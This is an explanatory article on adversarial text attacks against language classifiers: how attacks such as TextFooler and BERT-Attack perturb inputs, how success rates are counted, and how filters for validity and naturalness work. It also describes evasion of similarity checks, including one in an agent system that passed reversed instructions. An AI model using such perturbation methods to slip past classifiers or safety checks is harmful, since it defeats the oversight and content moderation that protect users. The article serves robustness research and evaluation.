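# Filtering adversarial text examples after generation, and what it does to attack success rates

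## What an adversarial text example is and how success is counted

An adversarial text example is a text altered so that a language model gets it wrong. Researchers use programs to generate these examples, often thousands at a time, to test how robust a model is. They start from an input that the model answers correctly, change some characters, words or sentences, and look for a version that it gets wrong. The model under test is called the victim model, and the change to the original text is called the perturbation. Much of the work dates from 2018 to 2021 and concerns classifiers, which are models that sort a text into one of a few categories, such as positive and negative film reviews.

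The usual measure of an attack is the share of inputs on which it succeeds, but that share can include questionable successes. A user of TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), pointed one out on the program's GitHub page. The original review read "to portray modern women the way director davis has done is just unthinkable", and its correct label was negative. TextFooler replaced "unthinkable" with "imaginable". The victim model, a classifier built on Google's 2018 language model BERT, switched its answer to positive, and the published results include this as a success. The user objected that a human reader would also call the new sentence positive, in which case the classifier made no mistake.

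Researchers can discard such examples after the attack has finished, which is called post-generation filtering. They disagree about whether to do this before reporting a success rate. "Adversarial filtering" is a different procedure. For example, AFLite, the method in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), removes "easy" items from a dataset over several rounds.

### Why text differs from images

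Adversarial examples first drew attention in image recognition, where an attacker can change many pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice. The altered picture looks the same to a person, so its correct label cannot have changed. This guarantee does not hold for text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, write that all changes to a text are perceptible and that replacing one word can drastically alter a document's meaning. Anyone who attacks a text classifier therefore has to check that the original label is still correct, which attackers of image classifiers could take for granted.

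Character encoding is an exception. Some characters look alike on screen but have different codes, and others do not print at all. One of the attacks in *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) replaces letters with look-alikes (homoglyphs) and inserts invisible characters. The sentence looks unchanged to a reader, but the victim model receives unknown or wrongly divided words. This kind of attack still works in some cases. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports a variant of the digit 7 that people read easily but most popular language models could not recognise.

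### The parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, and they break each attack into four parts:

- A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. Against a classifier the goal is usually any wrong label, sometimes one particular wrong label. Against a translation system it might be a translation in which every word has changed.
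- A transformation produces the allowed changes, for instance by swapping a word for one of its synonyms.
- Constraints reject unwanted candidates, such as those with a different part of speech or a low similarity score.
- A search method selects which changes to try, and in what order.

The search has to be selective because a text can have too many altered versions to try them all. A text of N words with M substitutes for each word has (M + 1)ᴺ − 1 altered versions (Yoo and Qi, 2021, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*). A 20-word film review with 50 substitutes per word has about 1.4 × 10³⁴.

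TextFooler replaces words greedily, one at a time. It deletes each word in turn, measures how far the victim model's confidence in the correct label drops, and ranks the words by that drop. Starting with the top-ranked word, it finds up to 50 candidate replacements with nearby word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar use close together. It keeps candidates with the same part of speech, then removes any that change the sentence too much, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. If any remaining candidate changes the predicted label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it makes the swap that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

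"Imaginable" passed all of these checks. The GitHub user blamed the word vectors, which gave two opposites a high similarity score. Opposites appear in much the same sentences, so their vectors, which are learned from usage, tend to be close together. TextFooler's vectors had been adjusted to push antonyms apart, but the adjustment evidently didn't work for this pair.

Perturbations also differ in how much text they change. At the character level, *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) turns "foolish" into "fo0lish", replacing an "o" with a zero. At the word level, TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor", and a BERT classifier's prediction changed from positive with 99% confidence to negative with 100% confidence. Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the input or add text to it. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a test set built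 from many attacks, includes examples that end with the repeated phrase "and true is true" and others that contain a random web address. It classifies misspellings as word-level changes, so "word-level" results from different papers may cover different kinds of changes.

### The attacks that recur

Besides TextFooler, six attacks come up again and again in work on filtering. They differ above all in where their substitute words come from.

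The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues uses the same kind of adjusted word vectors as TextFooler, but it keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most promising ones over up to 20 rounds. A2T, by Yoo and Qi, also takes synonyms from adjusted vectors. It ranks words by the gradient of the victim model's error, which takes one forward and backward pass through the model, whereas TextFooler needs an extra pass for every word. Yoo and Qi wanted an attack fast enough to produce training data. PWWS, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. It orders the replacements by combining how much the original word matters to the prediction with how much the best substitute lowers the model's confidence.

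Two attacks use BERT to propose words. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) blanks out a word, or adds a blank beside it, and has BERT fill the blank. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word in place and takes BERT's most likely predictions for that position. The proposed words tend to fit the surrounding sentence, but they can reverse its meaning because BERT's predictions do not separate synonyms from antonyms. For sentiment tasks, BERT-ATTACK therefore removes antonyms with a synonym dictionary.

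TextBugger combines character-level and word-level edits. For each important word, it tries inserting a space, dropping a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike character, and replacing the word with a near neighbour in a word-vector space. It then keeps the edit that lowers the model's confidence most.

These attacks are old for the field but still in use. *WADBERT* (2026), which presents a detector of malicious web requests, tests it with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and a variant of A2T, among others. BERT-Attack's altered requests scored above 0.92 for similarity to the originals, but the paper cautions that such scores do not guarantee that an altered request is still valid, or still an attack.

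### The raw attack success rate

The raw attack success rate is the share of correctly answered inputs for which the attack changes the model's answer to a wrong one:

raw attack success rate = (inputs answered correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) ÷ (inputs answered correctly before the attack)

"Wrongly" here means only that the new answer differs from the original label. At this stage, no one has checked whether that label still fits the altered text.

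For example, Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. Out of every 1,000 reviews, BERT labelled 860 correctly before the attack and 115 after it, so the attack succeeded on 745. The raw rate is 745 ÷ 860, or 86.6%. A review like the "imaginable" one is counted as one of the 745 successes.

The 140 reviews that BERT got wrong from the start are left out of both numbers, since no attack was needed to produce those errors. Alzantot and colleagues sampled only correctly classified inputs so that the victim model's ordinary accuracy would not distort the result. Dividing the 745 by all 1,000 reviews instead would give 74.5%, and counting every wrong answer at the end, whatever its cause, would give 88.5%.

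Published definitions are often looser than the formula. Yoo and Qi divide successful attacks by total attacks. The BERT-Attack paper describes the success rate as the counterpart of after-attack accuracy, which would be the 88.5% version if taken literally. Jin and colleagues say they divide wrong predictions by the total number of adversarial examples, but their numbers fit the stricter formula. On Yelp reviews, for example, their TextFooler attack cut the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of neural network, from 96.0% to 2.1%, and the reported success rate is 97.8%, which is 93.9 ÷ 96.0.

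Papers from 2026 adapt the same measure to newer models. Large language models sometimes refuse to answer, and *PivotAttack* (2026) leaves the refused inputs out of its evaluation. When the victim in *RL-ATTACK* (2026) is a model that writes free text, "accuracy" is the share of responses that a separate guard model still judges safe. *RL-ATTACK* also reports sentence-encoder similarity and the percentage of the text changed, much as Jin and colleagues did in 2019. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports the success rate alongside perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model and a common stand-in for fluency.

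These rates can share a name without being comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which attack is stronger, or which system is safer, rest on success rates that measure different things. Their running example is jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to produce material it is supposed to refuse. "Attack success rate" is also the standard term in jailbreaking research, but there a success is a forbidden response rather than a changed label.

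### Four kinds of constraint

Two attacks with the same success rate may have followed very different rules about how they could change a text. Morris and colleagues sort these rules into four kinds to give researchers a common vocabulary. They illustrate each kind with an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks the rule.

| Constraint | What it requires | A perturbation that breaks it |
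|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The new text means the same as the original | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammar | The new text is grammatically sound | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The new text appears unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

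The last line keeps the meaning and is passable English. It fails the non-suspicion requirement because a reader who knows the period may suspect tampering, since the first recorded use of "gonna" dates from 1806. Non-suspicion therefore depends on context, unlike overlap, which is measured by counting characters. A sentence that looks normal in a child's homework might look odd in an academic paper.

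In the classification by Morris and colleagues, attacks that swap synonyms, such as TextFooler, and attacks that insert or remove words aim to satisfy all four constraints. Character-level attacks do not guarantee correct grammar, and a paraphrase may share few characters with its source. Automatic constraints do not always preserve the properties they are meant to protect. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints to match human judgement, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. TextAttack's developers tell users in *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* to be "EXTREMELY mindful" of the quality of the examples that attacks produce.

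### Validity and naturalness

In scoring an attack, sameness of meaning is mostly a proxy for whether the correct label has stayed the same, and either can change without the other. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

Whether a word swap changes the correct answer depends on the task. Jin and colleagues discuss a model that must decide whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running, so swapping "kid" for "girl" in the second sentence changes the correct answer. In a film review, the same swap would probably leave the sentiment unchanged.

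Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, distinguish between validity and naturalness. An adversarial example is valid if people still give it the original label, and natural if readers take it for ordinary human writing. The researchers measure validity by asking people to label the text, and naturalness chiefly by asking whether a human wrote it or a computer altered it. Both properties matter to a real attacker. A hateful post that evades a detector fails its purpose if it no longer reads as hateful, and a phishing email in strange English may keep its message but still make the recipient suspicious.

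These examples show that either property can be present without the other. Each example's place in the table is based on an ordinary reading of it.

| | Natural | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | "terrible acting, terrible plot" → "horrific acting, horrific plot" | "Our server was great and we had perfect service" → "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services" |
| Invalid | "the food was good" → "the food was bad" | "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" → "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" |

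The "horrific" line comes from the genetic attack, and both unnatural examples come from TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan use the food sentence to show what BERT may produce without a check on meaning.

The "imaginable" review belongs in the invalid row and, arguably, in the natural column. It is slightly odd, but less so than some real film reviews, and it is grammatical, so a grammar checker should not reject it. The restaurant review with "faultless services" is valid but unnatural. A person asked only whether it is positive or negative would answer correctly and let it through.

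## Deciding whether to filter, and for what

A filter for naturalness would discard the "faultless services" review. Researchers largely agree that an example should not count as a success if its correct answer has changed. They disagree about examples that are valid but odd. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires attacks to be hard for people to notice. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that many real attackers have no reason to hide their changes.

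### The case for filtering

An attack is meant to find mistakes by the victim model, and the model arguably made none on the "imaginable" review. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, concludes that changing an example's correct answer defeats the purpose of generating it, and adds that few of the attacks it covers guard against this. The principle is hard to dispute but difficult to apply, because someone has to decide what the correct answer now is. Altered texts can be ambiguous, and Chen and colleagues let their human judges give such texts a middle score. A filter that can only keep or discard texts will remove some ambiguous ones on which the model arguably did make a mistake.

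The argument for naturalness is that people often read the text too. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, give two examples in reply to Chen and colleagues. A fake review may get past a website's filter, but it fails if shoppers dismiss it as computer-generated. Phishing emails can fail in a similar way, since security courses teach recipients to look for errors and poor writing. Morris and colleagues add the case of a plagiarised paper, which has to fool the plagiarism checker and still be grammatical. But human readers don't reliably stop attacks. A phisher who emails thousands of people needs only a few careless readers, so an email that most recipients would delete can still do harm.

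Unfiltered examples can also make a model look weaker than it is and distort comparisons between attacks. Chen and colleagues ran several published attacks on BERT classifiers for security tasks, including detecting fake reviews. Three people then scored 100 altered texts per attack on each of two tasks, from 0 (the harmful or deceptive meaning is gone) to 2 (it is fully preserved). BERT-Attack succeeded 94.6% of the time on one set of product reviews, but its altered texts usually lost that meaning, averaging only 0.45 for fake reviews and 0.35 for toxic comments. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, looks worse by raw success rate, at no more than 68.8% on the same reviews, but its altered fake reviews averaged 2.00.

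A filtered success rate can make a model look stronger than it is, because the filter may wrongly reject valid adversarial examples. Even with a perfect filter, an attack tries only some of the possible texts and can miss valid examples. A low filtered rate therefore shows that one attack found few examples that passed the filter, not that the model is safe.

### Who reads the text

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask what real attackers need to achieve. Their paper mostly concerns images, but later work on text builds on it. They complain that researchers have invented defences against attackers who make only tiny changes to a given input, without explaining why a real attacker would accept that restriction. They ask researchers to state a threat model, an account of who the attacker is, what they want, and what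 they can do. They sort attackers into five groups by the inputs each may submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that no one can detect | No compelling example found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alerting the guards |
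| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam that delivers an advertisement |
| Anything at all | An object or image that unlocks a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, someone streams a pay-per-view match and has to get past software that looks for copyrighted video. Cropping the picture or filming a television screen makes an obvious difference, but viewers tolerate it because they want to see the match. Morris and colleagues describe a similar case for text, in which someone alters a PDF to distribute it illegally. The readers know about the alteration and do not care, as long as the meaning is the same. A naturalness filter could discard such a document even though it serves both the distributor and the readers.

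Other readers are neutral or hostile. Gilmer and colleagues consider a harasser who posts compromising pictures of someone on social media. Viewers must recognise the victim, but it doesn't matter whether they notice the editing. Security guards, by contrast, will intervene if a disguise looks wrong. An attack needs to look natural only when a reader who notices something odd would stop it.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety often helps attackers, since it can give them deniability or more time before anyone detects the attack. But an attacker who cannot manage a subtle change may still succeed with an obvious one. They use a popular example from research on self-driving cars, in which an attacker slightly alters a stop sign so that the car misreads it. Knocking the sign over would be easier and would require no knowledge of machine learning.

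Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to text. Someone who posts abuse online wants to get past the detector and convey the abuse, and neither requires elegant English. The researchers therefore put success rate, validity and the number of queries to the victim model first, and the size of the change and the quality of the writing second. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) expresses similar doubt that spammers and social media users would bother with synonym substitution or paraphrasing, and tests simpler changes, including misspellings such as "Adversarial attacs rae harmless".

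A recent human study supports the claim that people can still recognise a message when its presentation is very unnatural. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) recruited 370 adults online to look for harmful messages in visibly altered comments. In the first round, 120 of them saw pairs of comments and chose the one whose harmful content was easier to recognise. The researchers used these choices to reduce 108 styles of alteration to 21. In the second round, the other 250 used their phones to read altered comments about hotels, films, restaurants, music or products. They reported whether they could recognise harmful content fully, partly or not at all, and typed what they had found.

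The typed answers were necessary because some participants reported partial recognition but reproduced the whole harmful sentence, while others reported full recognition but named only one or a few offensive words. The researchers corrected the ratings by hand. People recognised the harmful content of the attack texts more than 86% of the time. The researchers warn that ordinary readers might do worse, because the participants knew they were looking for harmful language. But the participants were not simply seeing harm everywhere, since people wrongly reported harmful content only 2.7% and 3.4% of the time in two separate surveys of harmless comments.

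Phishing and fake reviews still need to sound natural, because the reader has to believe them. Chen and colleagues expect spam and fake news to work better when they are fluent, and they give fluency a lower priority only where it conflicts with the main goals. Their argument also doesn't justify skipping the validity check, since even the pirate's customers want the real document.

Newer work has not always adopted these priorities. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests an attack on the security datasets that Chen and colleagues collected, but it measures the quality of the examples by sentence-encoder similarity, perplexity and added grammar errors. Perplexity and grammar errors, which Chen and colleagues ranked second, can contradict each other. When Chen and colleagues used their own attack on a set of tweets, the altered tweets had about 45 more grammar errors each than the originals but lower perplexity.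 They would probably have failed a grammar filter and passed a perplexity filter.

### Text that is odd but understandable

A public-facing model has to cope with users' typos, slang and dialect. Chen and colleagues recognise testing how a model handles such varied writing as a separate use of adversarial examples. *From Hero to Zéroe* allows altered texts that are rare in large collections of writing, as long as ordinary people can still make sense of them.

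However, attack programs and people tend to produce different kinds of odd text. Few diners would write that they "assumed faultless services", so a model's failure on that sentence is weak evidence of how it handles real reviews. A researcher studying slang or typos can collect real examples, much as *Perturbations in the Wild* draws on altered words that people have written. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, points out that the most important thing in ordinary use is how often a model receives inputs that it gets wrong. An attack's success rate does not measure this, because the attack searches for errors.

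Naturalness filters can also reject genuine human writing. In the study by Tonni and colleagues, people rated 17% of unaltered film reviews as probably or certainly altered by a computer. One such review, from earlier data by Morris and colleagues, described a family tearjerker "told with a heavy irish brogue", and five of its ten judges thought a computer had changed it. If unusual vocabulary is enough to raise suspicion, filters may well reject dialect writing more often than other writing. Researchers can check for this by running the filter on the original texts. If it rejects many of them, it is partly measuring the style of the dataset. Researchers could instead reject only examples that read worse than their own originals.

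Human judgements are also hard to repeat. Tonni and colleagues had three people rate each of 315 sentences on a five-point scale of suspicion, and all three gave the same score for only 43. Results also depend on the rule for combining judgements. Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022), in *NaturalAdversaries*, treat a text as toxic if even one of three judges does, whereas Chen and colleagues take a vote on validity. If researchers publish the question they asked, every individual answer and the rule they used, another team can more easily check these decisions and recompute the result under a different rule, even without the same judges.

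A discarded example may reveal a real fault in the model. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative. Morris and colleagues list this as an example that would make a reader suspicious, and a naturalness filter ought to remove it. But "gargantuan" gives little reason to conclude that the reviewer disliked the film, and an engineer would want to know about this error even if no attacker would exploit it. The obvious solution is to publish the rejected examples in a separate file, so that they remain available without counting towards the filtered success rate.

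### Whether natural examples still fool models

If natural examples fooled models as often as unnatural ones, a strict filter would have little downside. Gabriel and colleagues tested this on hate-speech detection and on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They define a natural text as one that is coherent, well-formed and probably written by a person.

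Their method writes new texts instead of altering existing ones. It first identifies the words that most influence a classifier's decisions. It then gives some of those words and the opposite label to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and has it write a text to match. One version estimates the influential words from the classifier's outputs alone, and the other uses the classifier's internal gradients. The researchers compared both versions with TextFooler and HotFlip, an older attack that uses gradients to choose replacement words. They sampled 150 examples from each method and had people judge each example's correct label and naturalness.

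| Task and method | Judged natural | Fooled the target classifier | Fooled a second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 59% |
| Hate speech: HotFlip | 27% | 30% | 55% |
| Hate speech: new texts, outputs only | 67% | 30% | 55% |
| Hate speech: new texts, gradients | 73% | 21% | 36% |
| Inference: TextFooler | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| Inference: HotFlip | 64% | 33% | 38% |
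| Inference: new texts, outputs only | 73% | 31% | 43% |
| Inference: new texts, gradients | 89% | 27% | 42% |

Natural examples still fool models, but usually less often. TextFooler had the highest success rate in every comparison, and the most natural method had the lowest rate against the target classifier on both tasks. But unnatural writing did not ensure success. On hate speech, HotFlip's texts were by far the least natural, yet they fooled the target no more often than the new texts based on outputs alone. TextFooler's lead was also smaller against a second classifier it had not been tuned to fool, at only three points on the inference task.

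These numbers cannot show how a naturalness filter would affect any one attack, because the four methods differ in much more than naturalness. They also come from classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap would be for current language models.

### Where validity and naturalness overlap

The arguments so far suggest always checking validity, and checking naturalness only when the threat model requires it. This policy works well for the cases above, since piracy and abuse require only validity, while phishing and plagiarism require both. It needs some adjustment for other tasks.

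Validity presupposes an original text with a correct answer to preserve. The texts that GPT-2 wrote for Gabriel and colleagues had no original, so people had to label them from scratch. The same problem arises when an attacker may submit anything, such as a student who feeds nonsense to an automated essay marker and receives a high grade. The nonsense preserves no earlier meaning, but the high grade is still a mistake. In every case, researchers need the correct answer for the text the model receives, and they usually get it by preserving the original text's answer.

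The part of the meaning that matters also varies by task. Chen and colleagues define validity separately for each security task. A toxic comment must remain abusive, and a message that leaks confidential information must still leak it, but the rest of the text can change freely. A general similarity score could therefore reject a valid attack for changing text unrelated to the label.

In some tasks, the label is a judgement about how the text reads. One of the datasets used by Chen and colleagues contains genuine and computer-generated product reviews, which the classifier has to tell apart. Suppose an attack alters a computer-generated review so that the classifier labels it human-written. If readers judge both validity and naturalness, the altered review is valid only if they still think a computer wrote it and natural only if they think a person did, so it cannot be both. For a genuine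 review that the classifier wrongly rejects, the two requirements are the same, because both require readers to think a person wrote it.

One solution is to take the label from a record of who wrote the review instead of asking readers. This works for a computer-generated review, which remains computer-generated however convincing it looks. It is less clear how to label a genuine review that a program has edited, since the result was not written entirely by a human.

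Grammar correction raises a similar problem. Tonni and colleagues mention attacks that target grammar correctors by inserting the kinds of mistakes people make. A filter that rejected ungrammatical text would remove every example in such a test. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English. There, an old-fashioned word can make a sentence look suspicious and also change its label.

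Text can also be so unnatural that no one can understand it, which makes it invalid. Chen and colleagues suspect that very uncommon substitute words caused BERT-Attack's low validity scores. A validity check will therefore remove some of the strangest examples without a separate standard for good writing.

The policy works with these adjustments. Researchers always need to establish the correct answer for each example. They also need to check that examples read naturally when a reader could stop the attack, or when they claim the examples resemble ordinary writing. In tasks where the label concerns style, grammar or authorship, they need to define the label first and make sure the filter does not determine it.

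### Choosing a filter by purpose

Gilmer and colleagues advise researchers to either describe a realistic threat or give another reason for studying small changes. *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety forum, likewise distinguishes between adversarial examples as a scientific puzzle and as a practical danger. The distinction affects filtering because an engineer looking for faults can learn from a sentence that no attacker would send.

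The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial examples used for training need to be realistic. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that training on unrealistic examples protected well against realistic attacks in botnet detection, but gave only limited protection for text and little or none for malware. However, they count TextFooler as a realistic attack, so their result for text does not show whether training examples need to read naturally.

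Public benchmarks need the most careful filtering, because many people will compare scores on them without inspecting the examples. Even then, a naturalness filter doesn't have to remove all imperfect English. *Adversarial GLUE*, for example, deliberately keeps typos.

| Purpose | What to filter for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security test | Validity, judged by whether the attacker's message or purpose survives. Add naturalness if a reader could stop the attack. | An attack that loses its message has failed, but readers may ignore or even welcome obvious changes. |
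| Fault finding | A known correct answer. Keep odd but understandable texts in a separate group. | Strange wording can expose a real error, but it should not inflate an estimate of the risk from attackers. |
| Training data | Correct labels. Choose the level of naturalness to suit the inputs expected in use. | A wrong label teaches the model a wrong answer, whereas the benefit of realistic examples varies by task. |
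| Public benchmark | Validity, and naturalness by a published standard that allows for typos, slang and dialect where users would write them. | A wrong label penalises models that answer correctly, and users need to know what kind of text the score covers. |

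## Filtering by automatic rule

An automatic rule computes a number for each adversarial example and rejects the example if the number falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. Such rules take few resources, and attack papers still report the numbers. *LBA* (2026) presents an attack for settings that allow few queries to the victim model. It reports the share of words changed, sentence-encoder similarity, perplexity and added grammar errors for its examples, and then also uses GPT-4o to check the examples. None of these numbers measures validity or naturalness directly.

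### Share of words changed

The simplest rule counts words:

share of words changed = words changed ÷ words in the original

A limit on the share of words changed cannot ensure that an adversarial example is valid, because changing even one word may change the correct label. In an invented example, changing "The service was awful" to "The service was great" replaces 25% of the words. The same swap in a 100-word review would replace 1%, and the correct label may change in both cases.

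The number of changed words shows how heavily an attack edits. In data analysed in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022), TextFooler changed 23.4% of the words in news items that averaged 38.6 words, or about nine words per item. Some papers count characters instead. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacks language models that review scientific papers, divides the difference in characters between the original and altered texts by their average length. By that measure, TextFooler and BERT-Attack changed about 7% to 14% of the text.

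### Perplexity

A language model assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a probability, given the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Many papers compute perplexity with GPT-2, but Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) use a fine-tuned BERT in their paper on the *R&R* attack. The table shows the calculation for the restaurant pair, using invented probabilities and counting each word as one token.

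| | "The service was awful" | "The service was great" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| service | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| was | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| awful / great | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Product of the four | 0.00001 | 0.00016 |
| Perplexity (product to the power −1/4) | 17.8 | 8.9 |

"Great" is 16 times as probable as "awful", and the fourth root of 16 is 2, so the perplexity halves. A perplexity filter would pass this example, although it means the opposite of the original. If the attack had instead chosen "execrable", with a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity would rise to 100 and the filter would probably reject the sentence, even though its label would still be correct.

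A perplexity rule is weaker for longer texts. In a 100-token text, making one token 1,000 times less probable raises the perplexity by only about 7%, if the other probabilities stay the same. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026), which alters the abstracts of scientific papers to fool automated reviewers, allows perplexity up to 1.2 times that of the original abstract. An abstract with one very strange word could stay within that limit.

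Low perplexity means that text is predictable, not that it is well written. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), a study of rewriting AI text in a human style, the human reference texts had a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.69, and the paper warns that scores far below this may indicate over-smooth prose. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) exploits the same weakness in a metric that gives higher scores for lower perplexity as long as the new sentence is similar enough to the old one. The attack replaces one word with a more predictable one, whether or not that corrects an error.

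The scores of original and altered texts can also overlap too much for any cut-off to work. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024) compared documents that a language model had altered to climb search rankings with the originals, and concluded that a perplexity filter would either flag too many originals or miss many altered documents. Another problem is that some source texts have high perplexity before they are altered. Comparing each example with its own original helps with this. On a set of hateful tweets, Xu and colleagues found that TextFooler's examples had lower perplexity than those of *R&R*. But TextFooler had mostly succeeded on tweets that were more predictable before the attack, with an average log perplexity of 3.24 against 3.94. The attack did not cause this difference, which is roughly a factor of two in perplexity.

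### Sentence-embedding similarity

A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector. The usual rule measures the angle between the original's vector u and the altered text's vector v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), on detecting machine-written text, uses this formula with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which TextFooler also uses.

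The similarity score depends on details that papers often leave out. TextFooler compares a window of 15 words around each change, whereas BERT-Attack compares whole texts. BAE compares each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up. One paper gives TextFooler's cut-off as 0.5 and another gives it as 0.878. These are probably the same limit on two scales, since the cosine of 0.5 radians is 0.878. Anyone who filters finished examples should compare them with the original text and report the encoder, the window and the scale.

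The best-known failure of sentence encoders is that they score opposites as similar. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that they give "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" a high similarity, for the same reason that word vectors place opposites close together. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020), Morris attacked the similarity check itself by replacing words with antonyms while keeping the score high. His program changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and USE still gave a similarity of 0.93. The victim model was comparing the sentence with one about two bearded men sitting side by side, and it correctly switched its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". An attack that relied on USE to check similarity would have recorded this correct answer as an error.

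A small change also has little effect on the similarity score of a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about funding for scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the reversal scored higher than the harmless edit. Comparing only a window around each change reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a 15-word window still contains 14 other words.

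In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a similarity check from a working AI agent system that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites in the test. One rewrite turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, far above the check's cut-off of 0.60. A stricter cut-off would not have helped much, because the altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, while 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993. The best possible cut-off had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and altered rewrites) of at most 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

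This is because people usually reverse an instruction by changing one word and paraphrase it by changing many, so a score that mostly reflects shared wording will favour the reversal. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original, the two best encoders did much better. Given one of each, they would score the paraphrase higher about 79% to 90% of the time. The study had only ten pairs in each test condition, and it tested instructions rather than adversarial examples. But it gives a good reason not to apply one cut-off to both word-swapping and paraphrasing attacks, since the filter would probably favour the word swaps even when the paraphrases were more faithful.

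### BERTScore

BERTScore compares texts token by token. An encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa gives each token a vector that depends on its context. The method then matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. For an altered text a and an original c, the formulas, as in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), are:

precision P = (1/|a|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, cⱼ)

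recall R = (1/|c|) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(aᵢ, cⱼ)

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

|a| and |c| are the numbers of tokens. Precision falls when the altered text contains something with no counterpart in the original, and recall falls when something from the original is missing.

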